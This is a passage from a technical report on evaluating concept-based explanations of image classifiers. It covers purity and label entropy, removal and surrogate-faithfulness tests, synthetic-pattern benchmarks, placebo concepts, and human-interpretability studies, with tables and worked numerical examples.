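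The results for location are worse. The researchers drew a heatmap for each of the 89 concepts that belong to a body part and checked whether its strongest region contained the centre of that part. The table shows the results for the most important concept, next to the share of centres that a randomly placed region of the same size would contain.

| Size of the region | Contains the body part | Random region |
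|---|---|---|
| 1/12 of the image | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 1/4 of the image | 33.4% | 25% |
| 1/2 of the image | 59.0% | 50% |

The heatmaps are only slightly better than chance, and a region fixed at the centre of the picture might do as well, since photographers tend to put the bird there. In one example, the heatmap for "grey leg" covered the whole bird. Aysel and colleagues attribute such errors partly to correlations between concepts. If grey legs mostly occur in certain species, a linear classifier can recognise them from the rest of the bird. *Probing the Probes* (2025) confirms that such classifiers often reach high accuracy through these correlations, and recommends judging them by other tests, including how well they locate the concept.

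These findings do not carry over directly to bottlenecks trained on annotations for each image, which Aysel and colleagues expect to do better. They also describe their measures as sanity checks, not as tests of how useful an explanation is. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* avoids heatmaps by calculating each concept score from a single image patch of known size. This makes the location of the evidence certain, but a patch showing a wing could still score highly for "grey leg" if the two often occur together.

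## Whether the network uses the concepts that score well

A concept can have the right name and the right place in the image and still have no effect on the network's output. Purity and label entropy cannot be used to detect this. Two small examples show that a concept can score perfectly and have no effect, or score poorly and have a large one.

### A pure concept without effect

Suppose a layer produces two numbers, a and b, for each of 100 photographs. They are (1, 1) for the 50 trucks and (0, 0) for the 50 buses. The classifier computes

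h(a, b) = 3a − 1.5

and outputs "truck" if the result is positive. Clustering the photographs by b puts all the trucks in one cluster and all the buses in the other, so the purity is 1 and the label entropy is 0. Yet setting b to zero in every photograph changes no output, because b does not appear in the formula. Setting a to zero turns all 50 trucks into buses.

Clusters based on a have the same members as clusters based on b. Any score computed from members and labels, including homogeneity and adjusted mutual information, must be the same for both, even though only a affects the network's output. Replacing the true labels with predicted ones does not help, because the network classifies every photograph correctly and the two sets of labels are identical. A random-forest proxy trained on b would also predict the output perfectly.

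This could happen if trucks in the training data had both tall cabs and large wheels. Earlier layers might detect both, while the classifier gave weight only to the cabs. Weights of exactly zero are probably rare in trained networks, but a very small weight has nearly the same effect.

### An impure concept with a large effect

Suppose a network distinguishes cars, buses, trucks and boats. The activation w is 1 if the photograph shows wheels and 0 if it doesn't. The score for "car" is 4w + c, where c is 1 for cars and 0 for everything else. The scores for "bus" and "truck" have the same form, but each replaces c with its own feature. The score for "boat" is always 2.

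A photograph of a car gets scores of 5 for "car", 4 for "bus", 4 for "truck" and 2 for "boat". Without w, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 2, so the network outputs "boat". It also outputs "boat" for every bus and truck. But if a cluster contains equal numbers of car, bus and truck wheels, its class purity is only 1/3 and its label entropy is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, the worst values possible with three classes.

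Part labels would correct this, because the cluster's purity against "wheel" is 1, but they would not help in the earlier example, where b could be a perfectly pure "wheel" concept that the classifier ignores.

The size of the effect also depends on which output one measures. If the network had no "boat" class, removing w would lower all three remaining scores by 4. The softmax function depends only on the differences between scores, so the probabilities would stay the same.

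### Removing a concept

The most direct way to test whether a network uses a concept is to remove the concept and measure how the output changes. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) compares several ways of doing this. ACE covers the concept's pixels with grey, and some later methods fill them with plausible image content. Other methods set the network weights associated with the concept to zero. CRAFT sets the amount of the concept to zero and rebuilds the activations from the remaining concepts. Researchers usually remove the most important concepts first and take a steep fall in accuracy or in the class score as a sign that the explanation is faithful.

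Kumar and Ahuja object that there is no reliable way to delete a concept. Covering part of the image with a grey patch or setting activations to zero may leave some of the concept in place, or change other concepts too. The altered image or activations may also be unlike any that occurred in training, and a nonlinear network can behave unpredictably in such cases.

For example, suppose a and b are always equal in real photographs, and the classifier computes

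h(a, b) = 3a + 10 × max(0, a − b − 0.5).

The second term is zero for every real photograph. If a researcher takes a photograph with activations (0.9, 0.9) and sets b to zero, the second term becomes 4 and the score rises from 2.7 to 6.7. The test would show a large effect for b only because setting b to zero created a combination that never occurs. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack on heatmap-style explanations that exploited this weakness. The attackers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs so that its reliance on undesirable features did not appear in the explanations.

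Removal can also miss a concept that the network uses. If h(a, b) = max(a, b) − 0.5, an image of a truck with activations (1, 1) is still classified as a truck when either activation is set to zero, but not when both are. Testing one concept at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters.

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that removal tests are unreliable and leave them out of their comparison. This conclusion seems too strong for the last layer, the layer they study. Each class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so removing a concept changes the score by exactly that concept's contribution, however unusual the resulting activations are. Their objection is stronger when researchers alter pixels or earlier layers.

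### Rebuilding the output from the concepts

Kumar and Ahuja ask whether the explanation contains enough information to reproduce the network's output, instead of testing what happens when they remove concepts. This requires a surrogate, a calculation that turns the concepts and their importances into class scores. They want it to be as simple as possible, because a reader has to do the same calculation mentally to connect the explanation to the output. They also require it to use every part of the explanation, and they count errors for all classes, not only the predicted one.

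Two earlier measures do not meet these requirements. The measure introduced with ICE rebuilds the activations from the concepts and passes them through the original classifier. The measure introduced with ConceptSHAP, another extraction method, trains a small additional network to rebuild them. Both ignore the importances shown to the user, so an explanation with completely wrong importances gets the same score as one with correct importances.

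Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses a weighted sum. The surrogate's score for class i is

ŷ(i) = Σ α(i, k) × u(i, k),

where u(i, k) is the amount of concept k in the image and α(i, k) is the importance of that concept for the class. Suppose the explanation for "truck" gives "wheel" an importance of 2 and "cab" an importance of 1. An image with 0.9 of "wheel" and 0.6 of "cab" then gets a score of 2.4. If the network's score is 2.7, the error is 0.3.

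SURF reports two errors:

score error = average of |y(i) − ŷ(i)| over all images and classes

probability error = average over images of ½ Σ |q(i) − q̂(i)|.

Here y(i) is the network's score for class i, and q(i) and q̂(i) are the network's and the surrogate's probabilities for that class. The probability error lies between 0 and 1. If the network's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the error is 0.2. Kumar and Ahuja use both errors because averaging over all the scores gives the predicted class little weight, while softmax can hide errors in the other classes.

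To check their measure, they took a ResNet-50 trained on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of about a hundred kinds of object. They used the weights of its last layer as a perfect explanation, then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the concepts as well. If the measure is sound, the error should grow with each replacement. The table gives the probability errors.

| Explanation | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure | SURF |
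|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.862 |
| Random importances and concepts | 0.882 | 0.125 | 0.883 |

Only SURF passes, though the probability error was large for both random explanations and hardly distinguishes them. The surrogate agreed with the network on the top class for 97.5% of the images when only the importances were random, and for 1.3% when the concepts were random too.

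A good SURF score also does not prove that the network uses the concepts. In the example with h(a, b) = 3a − 1.5, a and b are equal in every photograph, so an explanation that lists only b, with an importance of 3, reproduces h perfectly apart from the constant. Kumar and Ahuja's formal definition of faithfulness covers all possible activations, including cases where a and b differ, but SURF averages over test images. Removing b would reveal the mistake because h would not change. The two tests are complementary because removal checks whether a concept has an effect, and rebuilding the output checks whether the explanation leaves anything out.

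### Seven extraction methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja used SURF to compare seven methods, each with five concepts per output. They tested ICE, CRAFT, a sparse autoencoder and four others. ConceptSHAP looks for concepts that preserve the network's accuracy. CDISCO gets its concepts from a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simpler parts. MCD represents each concept by several directions in the activations instead of one, and HU-MCD is a variant that uses an image-segmentation model to find more recognisable concepts.

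The table shows results for the ResNet-50 on Caltech-101 and for a MobileNetV2, a smaller convolutional network that predicts attributes of CelebA portraits. The rank correlation measures how closely the surrogate's ranking of all the classes matches the network's, and 1 means the rankings are identical.

| Method | Caltech: score error | Caltech: probability error | Caltech: same top class | Caltech: rank correlation | CelebA: score error | CelebA: attribute accuracy |
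|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 | 6.77 | 50.7% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 | 5.55 | 76.1% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 | 6.87 | 19.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 | 7.75 | 51.0% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 | 2.83 | 96.6% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 | – | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 | 3.16 | 81.9% |

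Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the sparse autoencoder, which does best on Caltech-101, places about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. In a third task, where a vision transformer estimated people's ages, the autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. The other methods could not be applied to this task.

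CRAFT's results depend heavily on the choice of measure. Its surrogate agrees with the network on the top class for 90.6% of the images, but its probability error is about the same as a random explanation's. This can happen if the surrogate ranks the network's top class first but gives all the classes similar scores. In that case, multiplying every importance by the same large number would reduce the error. CRAFT's importances come from a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strongly the output varies with a concept, so there is no reason to expect them to be on the same scale as the class scores. Kumar and Ahuja could reply that readers see only the concepts and importances, and have to combine them somehow.

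Scale cannot explain CRAFT's low rank correlation, because rank correlation depends only on the order of the classes. However, someone who wants to know why the network chose "piano" may not care whether it ranked "lobster" above "chair". An explanation could account for the choice of "piano" well enough and still do badly on a measure that covers every class.

Kumar and Ahuja attribute the errors partly to how most of the methods extract concepts, which is from one class at a time. SURF then applies the "piano" concepts to pictures of lobsters, which weren't used to extract them. The autoencoder doesn't have this problem. It probably also helps that the autoencoder is trained to rebuild the activations, because nearly correct activations in the last layer produce nearly correct scores.

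Extracting more concepts did not reliably reduce the two errors. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of them, and the autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD with few concepts but less faithful with many. Its designers had used a removal test to conclude that it was more faithful than MCD.

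The benchmark does not include purity, so it cannot show whether purer concepts have lower SURF errors. SURF also applies only to the last layer. In earlier layers, the relation between activations and class scores is nonlinear, and a weighted sum of concepts is no longer a natural approximation of the rest of the network.

### Data with known patterns

Researchers can also build a dataset with known differences between the classes, train a network on it, and check whether an extraction method finds those differences. In *ECLAD*, Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe (2022) did this with artificial images whose components they had marked pixel by pixel. Labels for whole images can show that a concept and an attribute occur in the same images, but not that they refer to the same part of an image.

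ECLAD enlarges the activation maps of several layers to the image's size and stacks them, giving every pixel its own list of activations. Clustering these lists produces concepts with exact locations. In the tests, ECLAD's importance scores matched the known patterns better than those of earlier methods, but its concepts represented the patterns only about as well as theirs did. The earlier methods did not locate their concepts, so the researchers had to cut the images into segments and search each segment for every concept. This extra step could explain some of ECLAD's advantage.

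Two of the same researchers later worked on CENDRe, a method for convolutional networks that classify time series, such as vibration measurements. These networks slide their filters along a signal instead of across an image. To test CENDRe, Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026) generated noisy waves of 400 time steps and inserted a square, triangular or semicircular bump of 40 steps at a random position. The class depended on the bump's shape or on whether there was one. They trained three network designs 11 times each, giving 33 networks per dataset.

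Each extracted concept has an importance and a mask, which gives every time step a weight. The alignment between a concept and a pattern is the share of the mask's total weight that falls on the pattern. Two scores use this alignment:

representation correctness = average over patterns of the alignment of the best-matching concept

importance correctness = Σ (importance × best alignment with any pattern) / Σ importance,

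where the second formula sums over the concepts. For example, if one concept has an importance of 0.8 and an alignment of 0.9, and another has an importance of 0.2 and an alignment of 0.3, the importance correctness is 0.78.

Holzapfel and colleagues compared CENDRe with ECLAD-ts, a version of ECLAD for time series, and with MultiVISION, which clusters segments of the signal. These are the representation scores for three of the datasets:

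| Classes | CENDRe | ECLAD-ts | MultiVISION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semicircle or no bump | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Square or semicircle | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Triangle or semicircle | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.44 |

ECLAD-ts does clearly better than CENDRe on this score on all three datasets, though the researchers describe the two as comparable. CENDRe has the higher importance correctness.

Both scores, like purity, need a chance baseline. The researchers also count the absence of a bump as a pattern, because a network could learn to recognise it. Its region is the part of the signal outside the bump. A non-empty mask's alignments with the bump and with its absence add up to 1, so a single meaningless concept averages 0.5, which is close to MultiVISION's scores. Because a bump covers only a tenth of the signal, a mask spread evenly over all 400 steps has at least 90% of its weight in the "absence"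 region. By the formula above, such a mask could also produce a high importance correctness.

A more basic problem is that what distinguishes the classes may not be what the network learned. CENDRe's masks put the most weight on the corners of the square, and Holzapfel and colleagues suggest that the networks may use only part of the shape. If so, a method that marks the whole square scores better even though it describes the network less accurately. The experiment with coloured squares on cats and dogs avoided this problem, because changing the pattern after training made accuracy collapse.

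The result can also differ between networks trained on the same data. The random seed, which the researchers used for both training and extraction, accounted for 70% of the variation in representation correctness, while the number of small clusters that CENDRe starts from accounted for 2%. A test on one trained network may therefore be weak evidence about another.

### A placebo concept

In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe a case where descriptive scores stay high while the effect of the concepts almost disappears. They add a concept bottleneck to a trained network. Each concept has a vector whose length indicates whether the concept is present, and the output depends only on these vectors. Extra training terms, called alignment losses, penalise the network if absent concepts affect the output or present ones do not account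 for it.

The clearest results come from a network that steers one simulated aircraft behind another. It receives flight data instead of images and is not convolutional. Its four concepts form two pairs: pointing the nose ahead of the other aircraft ("lead pursuit") or behind it ("lag pursuit"), and climbing or diving.

The researchers measure the concepts' effects by taking similar situations that differ in one concept, such as climbing and diving. They swap the concept vectors step by step and record how much the steering commands change. They treat a concept's share of the total change as its share of the effect. Because the vectors come from real situations, they are less artificial than zeros, but their combinations may still be unusual.

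In one experiment, Rountree and colleagues added a fifth concept as a placebo, but they did not explain how they labelled it. The table also gives the disentanglement score, which is close to 1 if each number in the representation helps predict only one concept.

| Training | Disentanglement | Effect of the present concepts | Effect of the placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| With alignment losses | 0.999 | 94.5% | – |
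| Without alignment losses | 0.999 | 88.1% | – |
| With placebo and alignment losses | 0.999 | 67.0% | 28.2% |
| With placebo, without alignment losses | 0.999 | 0.9% | 98.2% |

For the network in the last row, the placebo accounts for nearly the whole effect. Yet this network identified the right concept in 95.7% of cases for lead and lag pursuit and 99.4% for climbing and diving, and it steered about as well as the others.

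The paper doesn't report purity, but grouping the situations by the predicted concept in each pair gives purities at least as high as these accuracies, 0.957 and 0.994. Together, the four concepts account for less than 2% of the effect, though someone who saw only these scores would conclude that the network uses four well-defined concepts.

Wrong labels had a similar but smaller influence. In a larger version of the aircraft network, trained with the alignment losses, making 10% of the concept labels wrong reduced the effect of the present concepts from 97.3% to 71.6%. Concept accuracy for lead and lag pursuit fell only from 96.4% to 96.2%.

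The evidence for convolutional networks is weaker. In a racing game, a convolutional network drives a car using the concepts "straight", "left" and "right". With the alignment losses, adding a placebo reduced the effect of the present concept from 75.3% to 51.3%, and the placebo accounted for 34.6%. Disentanglement rose slightly, from 0.914 to 0.935. The researchers do not report a placebo test without the alignment losses for this game, so they have shown the near-total loss of effect only for the aircraft.

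Descriptive scores did indicate a problem in one case. An earlier bottleneck design recognised the racing concepts with 90% accuracy, but its disentanglement was only 0.078. The concept that was present carried 33.1% of the effect, about what an even split among the three concepts would give.

Rountree and colleagues also tested a standard concept bottleneck on the CUB birds. It recognised 97.7% of the attributes correctly, but the attributes present in the image accounted for only 41.6% of the effect. The accuracy is probably too high, because the underlying network had been trained on about 80% of the test images. It is also debatable whether absent concepts should have no effect, since a missing attribute can be good evidence, such as the redstart's missing white throat.

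### Purity as a first filter

A defender of purity can reply that it is meant as a first filter for coherence, not a measure of use, and that researchers can test the remaining concepts for their effect on the output. Computing purity takes only a table of counts, while testing 250 concepts one at a time on 10,000 images takes 2.5 million runs of the classifier.

Coherence also makes the later tests easier to interpret. If a cluster is half wheels and half sky, and removing it lowers the truck score, the result does not show which half was responsible. When Lambert and colleagues split such a mixed cluster, almost all of its importance came from the part on the truck. CENDRe also uses a coherence score, the silhouette, to choose the number of concepts before it calculates their importance, so it doesn't need a separate run for each possible number.

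The reply holds if the labels describe the patterns that the clusters are supposed to contain, which for parts of objects means part labels. A filter that required a class purity of 0.8 would keep b, which has no effect, and discard the wheels, without which the network classifies every car as a boat. Even good part labels can omit a pattern that the network uses, such as a coloured square in the corner of a photograph. The filter also has to compare clusters of similar size and coverage.

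Researchers should therefore inspect or split a low-scoring cluster rather than delete it. In the last layer, calculating a concept's contribution takes little more than a multiplication, so it makes more sense to measure each cluster's effect first and then use purity to decide which influential clusters can have a single name. An influential cluster that mixes wheels and sky would then stay on the list until someone separated the two.

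## Whether people understand the concepts that score well

A concept can affect the network's output and still mean nothing to the person reading the explanation. To find out whether people understand a concept, researchers have to show it to them and give them a task they can fail.

### What the tests measure

In an intruder test, participants see several members of a concept and one outsider, and have to pick the outsider. This measures coherence. The members only need to share something the outsider lacks, and participants don't have to say what it is. The difficulty depends on the outsider. Among five car wheels, a piece of sky is easier to spot than a bicycle wheel.

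In a naming test, participants describe a concept in a word or two, and the researchers measure how well the descriptions agree. Agreement shows that people interpret the examples the same way, but they can all agree on a wrong name. The latent described earlier responds to yellow things, but people who saw only its top ten images would all write "school bus".

In a membership test, participants study examples of a concept and then decide which new images belong to it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), which deals mainly with language models, uses this as its criterion for interpretability. A latent is interpretable if a person can tell examples that activate it from examples that don't, whether or not they can put the concept into words.

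In an output-prediction test, participants use the explanation to predict the network's output. This is the only one of these tests that involves the classifier's decision. In the others, people can pick intruders, agree on names and recognise new members perfectly even when the classifier ignores the concept.

### The ACE experiments

In the 2019 intruder test by Ghorbani and colleagues, participants answered 99% of the questions on ACE's concepts correctly, compared with the one in six expected from guessing. They did almost as well on human-labelled concepts, so the test was probably too easy to show which of two good methods is better.

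In a second experiment, 30 participants saw four segments from one concept next to four random segments from the same class, and chose the more meaningful set. They chose the concept about 95% of the time, then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words accounted for 77% of the descriptions. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". They evidently saw the same thing but disagreed about whether the concept was the whole person or a part.

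Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE sometimes returns incoherent concepts, though never among the five most important for any of the 100 classes they examined. The experiments also provide little information about the many segments that ACE discards.

### The HU-MCD user study

*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD in a harder test on ten ImageNet classes, including airliner, zebra and police van. HU-MCD cuts photographs into regions with the Segment Anything Model, a network trained on outlines people drew, and clusters the regions by their activations in a ResNet-50.

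In each question, participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted and five concepts from the same class, each represented by its most typical examples. They had to choose the concept that the region belonged to. The paper calls the share of correct answers "prediction accuracy", but participants predicted which concept a region belonged to, not the network's output. They also marked which of the five concepts they could recognise and described those in one or two words.

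The 41 participants each answered 15 questions, five per method, giving 205 answers per method. To compare the descriptions, the researchers turned the words into vectors and measured how similar the vectors were, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region matched to the right concept | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
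| Recognisable and described differently from the other candidates | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

HU-MCD was significantly better than ACE and MCD on every measure except the one in the third row, for which the researchers report no test. MCD's concepts were about as recognisable as ACE's, but participants matched fewer regions correctly with MCD. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD's concepts for a class often look alike, so people recognise each one but can't tell them apart.

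ACE's 43% looks surprisingly low after its 99% in the intruder test. People can reliably match a region to one of five concepts from the same class only if those concepts differ from one another, and an intruder test may barely check this. The two tests also used different networks, and Grobrügge and colleagues ran ACE themselves.

HU-MCD's lead may come partly from how the concepts are displayed. Its regions follow the outlines of objects, whereas MCD highlights blocks from the network's grid of activations, and a clean outline is easier to interpret even if the grouping is no better. The chance level is also uncertain. The researchers put it at 20% and excluded anyone who scored lower, but participants could select up to three candidates. If an answer counted as correct whenever it included the right concept, someone selecting three at random would be correct 60% of the time.

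### Pure by class but mixed in content

All three methods extracted their concepts from one class at a time, so every concept in the study had a class purity of 1 and a label entropy of 0. Participants' accuracy still ranged from 31% to 70%, and class purity could not have predicted any of this difference.

It also cannot detect clusters that use the wrong unit. An example is the earlier cluster of 50 wheels, 30 pieces of sky and 20 pieces of asphalt, all from photographs of trucks. The name "truck" matches every patch's class label, but none of the patches shows a truck. If a researcher draws five of these patches at random for an intruder test, all five will show the same thing only about 3% of the time. Participants would usually see a mixture in which a headlight from a bus looks no more out of place than anything else.

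Showing each patch beside its original photograph can hide the problem, because participants may then name the truck. Ghorbani and colleagues showed the photographs in their naming experiment, but their random segments came from the same class, so seeing the class alone would not have told participants which set was the concept.

### How closely purity follows human judgement

The most direct comparison comes from Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*. They studied SeLa and MoCo, two ways of training a convolutional network without class labels, and sorted ImageNet photographs into 3,000 clusters with each. Their purity is based on label entropy:

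purity = 1 − H / log(number of labels).

With 1,000 labels, each 0.1 increase in purity halves the number of equally common labels that would give the same entropy. A purity of 0.5 corresponds to about 32 such labels, so a cluster with that purity could score only 0.03 on the majority-based measure used elsewhere in this report.

Participants saw ten images from a cluster and chose which of two new images belonged with them, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The wrong image came either from anywhere outside the cluster or from the cluster most similar to it. The researchers tested ten clusters in each range of purity and collected 600 answers for each cell of the table.

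| Purity | Equally common labels with the same entropy | SeLa, random wrong image | MoCo, random wrong image | SeLa, similar cluster | MoCo, similar cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 126–63 | 71.8% | 89.8% | 55.3% | 56.8% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 63–32 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 60.0% | 63.2% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 32–16 | 97.2% | 96.5% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 16–8 | 99.7% | 98.8% | 63.2% | 64.7% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 8–4 | 98.0% | 100.0% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
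| 0.8–0.9 | 4–2 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 2–1 | 98.8% | 99.2% | 72.2% | 74.8% |

Laina and colleagues write that high purity strongly correlates with interpretability, but they give no coefficient. There seems to be no published correlation coefficient between either purity or label entropy and human judgements of extracted concepts. The rank correlation between the seven purity ranges and the percentages in the table is 0.82 for SeLa and 0.86 for MoCo with random wrong images, and 0.75 for SeLa and 0.86 for MoCo with similar clusters. The correlation for individual clusters is probably lower, because averaging ten clusters at a time removes much of the variation.

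When the wrong images are chosen at random, accuracy rises steeply with purity at the bottom of the scale and hardly changes above 0.6, a pattern that the correlation doesn't show. Low purity can therefore help identify clusters that people will not understand, such as a collection of blurred photographs. But choosing a cluster with a purity of 0.95 over one with 0.65 makes almost no difference to accuracy on this test.

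Some clusters were clear to participants but had middling purity because ImageNet has no label for what they show. One consisted of babies, and its most common label was "bassinet". The images in others seemed to share a material or a shape, such as felt or a black circle.

When the wrong image came from a similar cluster, accuracy fell to between 55% and 75%, even for the purest clusters. Laina and colleagues attribute this to having so many clusters, three for every ImageNet class, which often splits one concept into several parts. Some splits make sense to people, such as indoor and beach volleyball, or portraits and full-body views of snow leopards. In other cases, the two clusters show nearly the same thing, and people cannot tell why they are separate, even though each is pure and easy to understand alone.

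In a further test, replacing the ten example images with written descriptions raised accuracy from 71.8% to 84.2% for SeLa's least pure clusters. A phrase such as "low quality photo" can convey what the images in a cluster have in common better than a few examples do.

Purity can also be measured with labels that people create. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, five annotators grouped and named heatmaps of a convolutional network's features for 12 species of birds. A feature was pure if its heatmaps were all in one named group. For the green jay, the purity of the same features was 0.44 with one annotator's groups and 0.75 with the groups of two others. Purity will tend to be lower when an annotator distinguishes more parts of the bird, even if the network is the same. For most species, the annotators left between 20% and 40% of the heatmaps unnamed, often because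 the heatmaps looked like noise, and the purity calculation omits these.

### Passing a test without understanding the concept

Choosing correctly between two images does not prove that a participant understood the concept. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, examined a common test in which people see the images that activate a feature most and least, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. They replaced the most activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry little information about the feature. For a ResNet-50, 62 participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time, apparently by working out what the feature was not. For a vision transformer, the figure was 53.6%.

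These baselines change the comparison between the two networks. An earlier study had reported 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Measured from the baselines instead of from 50%, the transformer is ahead, with a margin of about 26 points against 23 for the ResNet-50. The test used by Laina and colleagues doesn't show the least activating images, so people can't use this shortcut there. But when the wrong image is random, a vague impression such as "animals outdoors" may be enough to pick the right one.

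Colin and colleagues instead asked people to click on the place in a new image where a feature responds, or to describe the feature in their own words. They tested sparse-autoencoder latents from six vision transformers and analysed answers from 377 participants. People were most confident when describing DINOv2's latents, rating their confidence at an average of 3.68 on a five-point scale. Yet DINOv2 scored lowest on the clicking task, and participants agreed least in their descriptions of its latents. These results are for transformers, but they are a reason to be cautious about any study that only asks people whether a concept is recognisable. In the HU-MCD study, participants likewise recognised half of MCD's concepts but matched less than a third of the regions correctly.

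### How many concepts people can use

A long list of concepts may be hard to use even if each concept is clear. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested this with 125 people recruited online. Each saw photographs with a list of 8, 16 or 32 named concepts and marked which were present. A formula then turned the marks into scores for four kinds of scene, and the participant guessed which scene the network had chosen. A comparison group saw ten example images per scene instead of concepts.

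| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts recognised | Network's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

Guessing among the four scenes would be correct 25% of the time. The concepts helped little more than the example images did. The researchers had chosen only photographs for which marking the concepts correctly gives the right answer, so people went wrong mainly in recognising the concepts, not because of the formula.

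Participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing how often each one matched the network. Most preferred 8 (28%), 16 (33%) or 32 (21%), and only 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation should contain no more than 32 concepts. This limit reflects these preferences. Participants predicted the output no worse with 32 concepts than with 16, and they were already worse at recognising concepts with 16 than with 8. The researchers note that developers looking for errors in a network might accept longer lists than these participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

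The limit applies to the number of concepts a person reads at one time, not to the total a method extracts. Kumar and Ahuja, who also argue for short explanations because working memory is limited, report that ICE is usually set to extract 10 concepts per class, and CRAFT and ACE 25 each. These numbers are all below 32, but someone comparing ten classes with ACE could face 250 concepts.

Later work supports short lists but doesn't establish a better limit. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) controls the number of concepts that contribute to each prediction, partly to keep explanations concise. In the human study for *Clarity* (2026), participants judged whether a network's answer was correct from the concepts displayed, and the researchers showed at most 70 concepts to avoid overwhelming them. In one of the paper's examples, one method selected 20 concepts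 for an image, 10 of them correct, while another selected 54, 11 of them correct.

People who can predict the network's output may also not do their own task any better. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which people improved at two game-like tasks after a session with concept-based explanations. They played without help before and after the session, so the experiment shows that the explanations can teach, but not that they help during a decision. In another experiment, letting people correct the concepts helped somewhat, especially when the network was inaccurate, but the experiment had no comparison group without AI support.

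### A purer clustering that is harder to read

Splitting clusters tends to raise purity, but it also lengthens the list of concepts. Suppose a dataset has 3,200 patches showing eight parts of vehicles, 400 of each. An algorithm forms eight clusters, each with 360 patches of one part and 40 of another, such as 360 wheels and 40 headlights. The purity is 0.90 and the label entropy is 0.47 bits. A second algorithm splits each of these clusters into four, so the wheel cluster becomes three clusters of 120 wheels and one of 40 headlights. The purity is now 1 and the entropy is 0, but the reader has 32 concepts with only eight names.

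The figures from Ramaswamy and colleagues give a rough idea of the cost. If readers recognise 71.7% of eight concepts and 56.8% of 32, and recognition is independent of whether a patch fits its cluster's name, the share of patches that are both correctly named and recognised is

8 clusters: 0.90 × 0.717 = 0.65

32 clusters: 1.00 × 0.568 = 0.57.

The purer clustering conveys less information and takes 46 seconds per image instead of 17. The real loss could be greater, because the concepts in the experiment had different names, whereas here the reader also has to tell four groups of wheels or headlights apart. But the longer list might be worth the time if the three groups of wheels showed car, lorry and bicycle wheels.

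*HOLE* (2025) combines purity, weighted 0.7, with a second score, weighted 0.3, that falls when a class is spread over several clusters. If the second score is the inverse purity defined earlier, the eight clusters get 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.90, and the 32 clusters get 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.79. The inverse purity of the 32 clusters is only 0.30 because the largest cluster for each part holds 120 of its 400 patches. The eight clusters therefore rank higher, as they do in the estimate for readers.
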